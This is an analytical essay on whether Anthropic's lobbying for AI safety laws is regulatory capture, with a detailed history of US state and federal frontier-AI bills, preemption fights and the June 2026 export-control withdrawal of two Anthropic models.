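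Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, had made a fuller argument in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's account of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked them because they shut down legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI make the respectable case for regulation, and the heads of leading companies profit when regulation keeps out start-ups and open-source developers. The argument doesn't require anyone to lie, so showing that many safety advocates are sincere doesn't refute it.

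Developers of open models make a similar complaint. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying to capture AI regulation, and warned that open research would suffer. The commercial motive is plausible, since a free model limits what other companies can charge. In December 2026, after Amodei described his part in drafting AI bills, some online critics said he wanted to suppress open models that threaten Anthropic's business, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

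Critics on the left are suspicious too. The writer Cory Doctorow, a longtime opponent of technology monopolies, has argued that warnings about all-powerful AI also serve as advertising for it, because investors will pay a great deal for a machine that might transform the world. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), the journalist Timothy Noah calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

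On the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture" because he thinks big business originated the regulations. Amodei's December post gives this some support. In it, he wrote that in 2024 he personally drafted several alternative structures for SB 1047, a California safety bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter asking for amendments, and called the governor. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic later pushed for bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that were stronger than the law California eventually passed. This is a lot of influence for one company, but whether it is capture depends on how it affected the rules.

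### How a rule can help a company it regulates

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed how a company can profit from something that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs by more. The competitors then sell less or charge more, which lets the company raise its price. The company gains if, at its existing level of sales, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

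Suppose a company sells 100 units for 10 each, at a cost of 6 each, for a profit of 400. A rule adds 0.5 to its cost per unit and 2 to its competitors', and the market price rises to 11. If the company still sells 100 units, it now makes 4.5 on each, or 450 in total, and its customers pay for the gain through the higher price. It gains even if its competitors stay in business, and it never has to sell at a loss, which it would have to do in a price war.

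A fixed cost, such as the price of an annual audit, doesn't make each extra sale more expensive, so it doesn't directly push up prices. But it helps a large company if it drives smaller ones out or stops new ones from starting. The next table assumes that complying with a safety law costs every company $10 million a year.

| Company | Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
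| A small start-up | $20 million | 50% |
| A mid-sized developer | $500 million | 2% |
| Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2025 | $5.6 billion | 0.18% |
| Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.015% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2025 | about $400 billion | 0.0025% |

Each rate for Anthropic is four times a quarter's revenue as reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At the later rate, the law's burden on the mid-sized developer would be about 136 times its burden on Anthropic.

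Anthropic would still need enough new customers to recover its own $10 million. If it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs $25 million in new sales, or 5% of the mid-sized developer's business. If that developer closed and all its customers moved to Anthropic, Anthropic would net $190 million. That is less than 0.3% of its revenue, so the customers alone would hardly justify a national lobbying campaign. Preventing a small company from growing into a serious competitor could be worth far more.

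European privacy law provides some evidence that this can happen in technology markets. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside services, such as advertising and analytics, before and after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. A week after it did, use of these services for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it persisted in advertising.

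Large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken that law. A company can therefore gain from a rule it didn't want, just as the drug companies in Carpenter's account gained from a regulator they hadn't captured.

### Small companies, large rivals and open models

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a rebuttal, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). Amodei said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also noted that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies earning less than $500 million a year.

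The first reply is convincing only for start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Most do, and Anthropic does want them to prosper. But a few train their own frontier models, and Anthropic could gain if a law made that harder.

The revenue threshold is a better answer. It spares the companies in the first row of the table, which a fixed cost could put out of business, and means that a company with the full duties would pay at most about 2% of its revenue. Some of the problem remains, because a developer whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million suddenly faces a $10 million bill. Legislators can also lower the threshold later. But a company that mainly wanted to block start-ups would have little reason to support a law that spares most of them.

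Anthropic's most dangerous competitors are large companies, which a fixed cost of this size wouldn't hurt. Amodei recalls that all the large companies detested SB 1047 in 2024, but if strict rules were a good barrier for big companies, Google should want them more than anyone. Amodei has a stake in the debate, but OpenAI and Meta did oppose the bill publicly. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI was then a newcomer trying to catch up. OpenAI's president later helped fund Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation.

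This history is strong evidence against a general plot by leading companies to obtain strict rules. It is weaker evidence for the period after September 2026, when several of their heads endorsed a slowdown. By December, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) included a section on OpenAI's own wish to pace AI development. The history also doesn't rule out that Anthropic alone seeks strict rules to keep rivals out, because one large company may find a rule cheaper to follow than the others do.

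Delay could create a much bigger cost difference between companies than the price of an audit. If a new model would add 5% to the revenue of a company earning $68 billion a year, each month's delay would cost the company about $280 million in sales. If Anthropic already ran the tests that a law required, while an equally large rival needed an extra month for them, the law would cost Anthropic almost nothing and the rival about $280 million per release. Anthropic would have an obvious reason to want the law. But the law would also make the rival test its models properly, which is the purpose of a safety law, so it could reward Anthropic for being careful without harming the public.

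Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint than start-ups do. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, but a developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw the copies, and users can strip out many of the safeguards. If regulators test a model as people could actually use it, the same model might pass as a closed product and fail as an open one. A company whose business is open publication could then lose the whole product, and a revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies wouldn't help a large one.

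That burden would fall on Anthropic's competitors but not on Anthropic, which keeps its best models closed. The rule would be unfair if it exaggerated the danger of open models or banned open publication without first testing the model. But if the extra danger is real, the extra burden reflects it. The dispute is then about how dangerous a particular model is, which can't be settled by knowing who profits from the rule.

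### What Anthropic proposed in public and in private

Anthropic's proposals are better evidence of what it wants than its general statements about safety. It published one in June 2026 alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Amodei argued that voluntary measures and disclosure were no longer enough. He wanted the government to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft, which must pass technical tests and which regulators can ground.

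By September Anthropic had also given a confidential draft bill to some congressional offices. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (Reuters, 2026) says Politico published it on 16 October, citing three people who knew of the company's efforts. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the bill's terms.

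| | June proposal | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Compulsory for models above a computing threshold | Compulsory assessment by outside evaluators |
| Who may evaluate | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; developers may pay them |
| Who can block a model | The government, in light of the evaluation | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
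| Grounds for blocking | Unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| State laws | States keep an important role, according to Anthropic | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not on child safety or civil rights |

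The weaker control over evaluators could make the tests less reliable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least burdensome audit at the lowest price. An evaluator that finds an imminent danger must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but a developer can choose an evaluator that is unlikely to find one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that this evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

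Blocking a model would also be hard. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft didn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft also barred other agencies from suspending a model, and Hashim writes that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. He concludes that it might be harder to stop a dangerous model under this bill than under existing law.

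Anthropic took the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people from California law, where they help define the risks that a developer has to plan for and report on. In the draft, they would instead limit when the government can act. The attack on Hugging Face probably fell far below both thresholds. A model that had carried out such an attack could stay on the market unless the department proved that something much worse was imminent.

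In a few places, the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill before Congress. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. But under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

This is poor evidence for Sacks's accusation. A company trying to shut out smaller competitors would want expensive audits and scarce evaluators, but the draft would have made audits cheap. The changes would mostly have protected large developers from having a model blocked, which could cost a company of Anthropic's size far more than any audit. If Congress had passed the draft and it had displaced better rules, the result would have resembled corrosive capture much more than classic capture.

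Anthropic had a reason besides profit to fear a government with broad powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Hashim and Mowshowitz both see the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself. Wanting that protection is understandable, but a court could guard against political abuse without starting from such a high burden of proof.

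### How Anthropic explained the draft

Anthropic's account changed over seven weeks. When the draft leaked, a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a longer reply, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few offices that wanted to see it, and left out some of what Anthropic hoped to pass. He accepted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said Anthropic wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider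 the risk thresholds.

Cimino was less willing to give way on the power to halt models, which he said needs protection against abuse. He compared the draft with emergency powers over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. For AI, he wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes would be irreversible.

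On 7 December Amodei said he had never read the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he said his staff had gone beyond their task. He took responsibility for the mistakes of packaging the text like a finished bill and overriding too much state law. He said he hadn't read it because Anthropic wasn't seriously trying to pass it, and that for a real bill he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

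That may be true, but it fits badly with the spokesperson's first statement that Congress should act on these policies. Congressional offices also could not have known that the chief executive hadn't approved the text. A draft can shape a law even if its sponsor regards it as a sketch, because legislators can learn from it how little the most safety-minded company would accept.

Anthropic's public position has since become stricter. In November Amodei proposed a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The next text Anthropic gives to Congress will show whether its private requests have changed too.

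### What would separate the two motives

Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill millions of people would ask for strict rules, and so would someone who wanted to burden competitors, if the rules were the right kind. If we initially think a company is equally likely to have either motive, and either would lead it to support a certain bill nine times in ten, then we should still think the two motives equally likely after it supports the bill.

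We learn more from proposals that the two motives would lead it to treat differently:

| Proposal | A company that fears the danger | A company that wants a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| The government pays for safety tests at small and open developers | Supports it | Resists it |
| Small developers are exempt while their models are far from dangerous | Accepts it | Resists it |
| A limit on capability lets slower companies catch up with the leader | Accepts it | Prefers a limit that preserves its lead |
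| Regulators can block the leader's own models | Accepts it, with protection against abuse | Tries to make it hard to use |

The first proposal may reveal the most about a company's motives because it keeps the safety test but removes the fixed cost. Suppose 80% of companies that fear the danger would support it, but only 20% of those trying to keep rivals out would. If we start out thinking the two motives are equally likely, a company's support should raise our estimate that it is sincere from 50% to 80%. An open-weight developer could still fail the safety test, but it could not object to the fixed cost.

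Anthropic's record is mixed. It supported an exemption for smaller companies, which is evidence against the theory that it wants rules to keep rivals out. But it publicly asked for a blocking power and privately asked for a weak one, which suggests that it doesn't always put safety first. The speed limit is ambiguous evidence until Anthropic explains how it would work, because holding every company to the same pace would preserve Anthropic's lead.

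The timing of Anthropic's request for regulation is slight evidence that it wasn't trying to keep rivals out. Amodei asked the Senate for regulation in July 2023, when Anthropic had few customers and any fixed cost would have been a heavy burden. A founder who expected to win might have wanted a barrier in place early, but most companies in that position would have worried about surviving first. Whether Anthropic keeps asking for strict rules if it falls behind would be stronger evidence.

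Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity if outsiders can check their size. Even so, Anthropic's leaders may sincerely fear AI and still find it easier to believe in rules that suit their business, so the content of a bill matters more than whether they are sincere.

### When the accusation is used against every rule

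Critics of a safety bill can say it would damage innovation if the industry opposes it, or call it regulatory capture if a leading company supports it. Someone who uses both arguments can reject any law without looking at what it contains. Amodei complained in September that Anthropic's calls for regulation drew accusations of regulatory capture. The administration made a similar accusation when it called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging".

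It is fair to ask who would profit from a bill, particularly when one of the companies helped write it, and the answer can improve the bill. If an audit would ruin small developers, legislators can raise the threshold for requiring one or pay for it. If a licensing board would be full of the leading companies' former employees, legislators can restrict who sits on it. Accusing a company of seeking rules to keep rivals out becomes unfair when it replaces this work, because a bill that benefits Anthropic doesn't necessarily harm the public.

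A rule that reduces competition can still be worth keeping if it prevents more harm than it does to companies and customers. If Anthropic had lobbied for such a rule to weaken its rivals, that would be what Moss and Carpenter call weak capture, and repealing the rule would still do more harm than good. Legislators should still look for a version that reduces competition less.

Keeping out competitors might make a race safer, since the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model rises with the number of racing companies. Anyone who objects to a barrier on the public's behalf therefore has to consider its effect on safety as well as on competition. The possible safety benefit still isn't a good reason to give Anthropic a monopoly, which would raise prices and put enormous power in a few hands.

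The accusers also have interests at stake. Sacks and Andreessen are venture capitalists, and Andreessen helps fund Leading the Future. LeCun worked for Meta, which was then publishing its models openly. These interests don't make them wrong, just as Anthropic's don't make it wrong about the danger. But a critic who distrusts Anthropic's support for rules because the company might profit from them should distrust Andreessen's opposition for the same reason.

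Other critics start from the same suspicion but want more regulation. Noah wants rules that the leading companies don't design. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but thinks regulation should change the incentives of an industry now racing for customers and investors. Doctorow argued in 2022 that industries capture their regulators when so few companies remain that they can easily agree on what to ask for. He warned that giving up on regulation as hopeless would leave the same companies with no restraint at all, and wanted governments to break up their power.

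These critics' answer to capture is better than having no rules, but it requires legislators to find enough people who understand frontier AI and don't work for the companies. Congress could take Anthropic's advice on how a test works and let others decide who runs it, what counts as failure and who can stop a release. The October draft shows why the company shouldn't make those decisions, even if it is sincere about the danger.

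## How American AI safety bills were blocked, weakened or passed

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers. These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and none prohibits a company from releasing a dangerous model. Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models or a law overriding the states. Yet in June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models, one of them three days after its release, without new legislation.

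### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version the legislature passed that August covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. If a violation caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

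OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from publishing their models openly. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes and later said that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks.

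Some of those changes weakened the bill. Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency, and the attorney general lost the power to sue over poor safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat. The legislature then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

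Newsom had reasons for the veto other than the companies' lobbying. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

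That objection is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it too covered only the largest developers. The two texts differ much more in what they require of those developers. Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom had publicly worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers, which was one of the companies' main arguments. The companies therefore probably influenced the veto, although nobody can show that he would have signed the bill without them.

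### SB 53, the law that replaced it

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and some third-party checks. Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

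Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote. OpenAI asked the state to treat a company as compliant if it had accepted similar federal or European commitments, because duplicate rules would slow American developers. Several trade associations opposed the bill, but the fight was milder than over SB 1047. Most of the leading companies had already published frameworks, so the law mainly turned a voluntary practice into a duty. Companies can still rewrite their frameworks, but the duty matters because they can now be fined for ignoring what they have published. By contrast, in 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without breaking any law.

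An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030. Wiener removed this requirement shortly before the final votes. Newsom's experts had favoured third-party checks, so their advice doesn't explain the change.

Amodei gives a non-political reason for light rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws could have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first and helped pass the laws in all three states. This is a good argument against writing a particular safety test into a statute in 2024, but a weaker one against audits, because an auditor can check whether a company keeps its own promises without knowing which tests are best.

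### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, the legislator whom Leading the Future later spent heavily to defeat. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025, after reportedly proposing to replace nearly all of its text with California's.

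| | As the legislature passed it | As agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
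| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |

Trade groups and investors had opposed the original bill. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, complained that it would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried that the bill could burden smaller companies. After Hochul agreed on the changes, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law and repeated their calls for a federal one.

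The wish for one standard explains some of the changes. Companies had complained for years that each state would write different rules, and Hochul presented the agreed text as a common benchmark with California's. That wish doesn't explain all of the changes, since the 72-hour deadline is much stricter than California's 15 days and California has no equivalent of the new office. Hochul went beyond California on reporting, supervision and fines for repeat violations, but not on stopping a release. The agreed fines are only a tenth of those the legislature had passed. The release ban and the large fines were the two parts that could have set a company back the most in a race.

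New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### Illinois brings back the audits

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

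Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI soon proposed copying it into federal law. By then, both companies could accept audits more easily because they were already publishing frameworks and inviting in outside evaluators. Illinois legislators also had two laws to copy from, whereas Wiener had started with none. The wait between the law's signing and the first audit year may give auditors time to hire and train people, but a company that released a new model every three months would release six in that time.

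The next table shows which duties from the bills that legislatures passed in California and New York survived into the state laws.

| Duty | Bills that contained it | State laws that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | SB 1047, RAISE as passed | California, New York, Illinois |
| Report serious incidents | SB 1047 and RAISE as passed, within 72 hours | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours |
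| Protect whistleblowers | SB 1047 | California |
| Annual outside audit | SB 1047, from 2026 | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | SB 1047, RAISE as passed | None |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | None |
| Identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model | SB 1047 | None |

### The moratorium on state laws

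In May 2025, while these state bills were moving forward, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. It contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for the moratorium. Sam Altman told senators that month that OpenAI could hardly comply with 50 different sets of rules, and supporters said a patchwork of state laws would help China. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times*, arguing that a ten-year ban was too blunt when AI was changing so fast.

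Budget bills can avoid the filibuster only if their provisions affect the budget, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

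This was a heavy defeat for the largest companies, and federalism was a major reason. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties had objected to losing their states' powers. Many of them cared more about children, consumers and musicians than about catastrophic risks, but their opposition also protected frontier safety bills. Federalism gave the companies more legislatures to lobby, but it also prevented them from ending state regulation with a single vote.

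### Preemption by executive order

Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn to pass preemption by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December President Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous, and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states with such laws.

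A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order could only threaten states with lawsuits and loss of funds, and ask Congress to act. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House followed the order in March 2026 with recommendations to Congress for a single federal approach. The threat didn't stop New York or Illinois. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following year. The threat may have made some governors more cautious, and it gave Hochul another reason to settle on rules close to California's.

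### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, days after congressional aides returned from their industry-funded trip to Austin. According to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Government-licensed organisations would audit them. In return, the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

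Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the bipartisan AI bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Shaw reports that the watchdog group Public Citizen objected that the draft "strips states of their authority" to respond to harm.

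The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal from OpenAI for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI would have to follow those state laws anyway, so it would accept few new duties and gain protection from stricter state rules. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to want the deal, but there is also a respectable public argument for it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* that although cities can license robotaxis, developing frontier models is plainly interstate commerce and needs a national law.

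On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

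| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual outside audit; register with the government |
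| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Let a licensed evaluator judge whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

An auditor checks only whether a company has kept to its own framework, so a company that promises very little can pass, whereas a licensed evaluator has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The evaluator sends its report to the government and the company at the same time. The government could license only evaluators that had shown their independence from the AI industry, a requirement missing from Anthropic's leaked draft. The spending test also covers companies that have raised billions but sell very little, which the state laws' revenue thresholds would miss.

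The bill also contains an emergency power far stronger than anything in the state laws. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, its release or its use inside the company. A preliminary order could last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

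Other parts of the text favour developers. The responsible official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If companies learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some could fall outside the law, and only Congress could change it to cover them again. The bill defines adequate safety as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use this definition to justify considerable risk. The July bill leaves out the June draft's protections for whistleblowers.

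Its preemption clause is narrower than the draft's but has no end date. States could no longer "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. A state could argue that the word "new" exempts existing laws, but developers would argue that it covers any duty the federal law doesn't impose. Child safety laws and most rules for businesses that use AI would survive, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal duties.

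The timing is also a problem. Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but companies would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up an incident reporting system. If the clause covers existing state laws, developers could spend months with fewer binding duties than they have now. Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties apply. A company's reaction to such an amendment would be informative.

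### Why Congress hasn't passed it

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced, and in September LegiScan's record showed no further action. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee to work through the text that month and to add language on containing AI systems after the attack on Hugging Face.

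Interest in regulation had grown by then, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw no quick way to pass anything. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the pre-election recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. At the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

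Ordinary legislative obstacles almost fully explain why the bill has not passed, though lobbying may have contributed. The sponsors introduced a long, technical bill just before the August recess in an election year. Two committees had to consider it, and the president preferred voluntary commitments. Few bills become law in two months under those conditions, even if no company objects. If both chambers do not pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

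### The models that the government withdrew in June

On 2 June, while Congress was considering the Obernolte and Trahan draft, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before their release. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the order with comments by CNAS researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing licensing. According to an analysis in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have made the system compulsory by order without authority from an existing statute or a new one.

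Within ten days the Commerce Department was relying on an existing power, export controls. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June after assuring the government that the model was safe. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around the model's safeguards. Officials spent the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and imposed the controls when that failed.

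The department's letter of 12 June told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Cody, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, 2026). A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the weakness (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

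The government partly lifted the controls two weeks later and ended them in time for Anthropic to restore both models on 1 July, after the company agreed to extra safeguards. Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain because customers could get similar capabilities elsewhere. In the race models, a rule that binds only one company has the same weakness, because that company's rivals can carry on.

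Amazon's part in the episode also shows how one company can help the government learn about another. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also develops competing models, so it had commercial reasons both to protect Anthropic and to harm it. A person familiar with the discussions told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

### Why critics call it licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his reasoning in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide which standards a model has to meet, who may use it first and when the public can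 have it.

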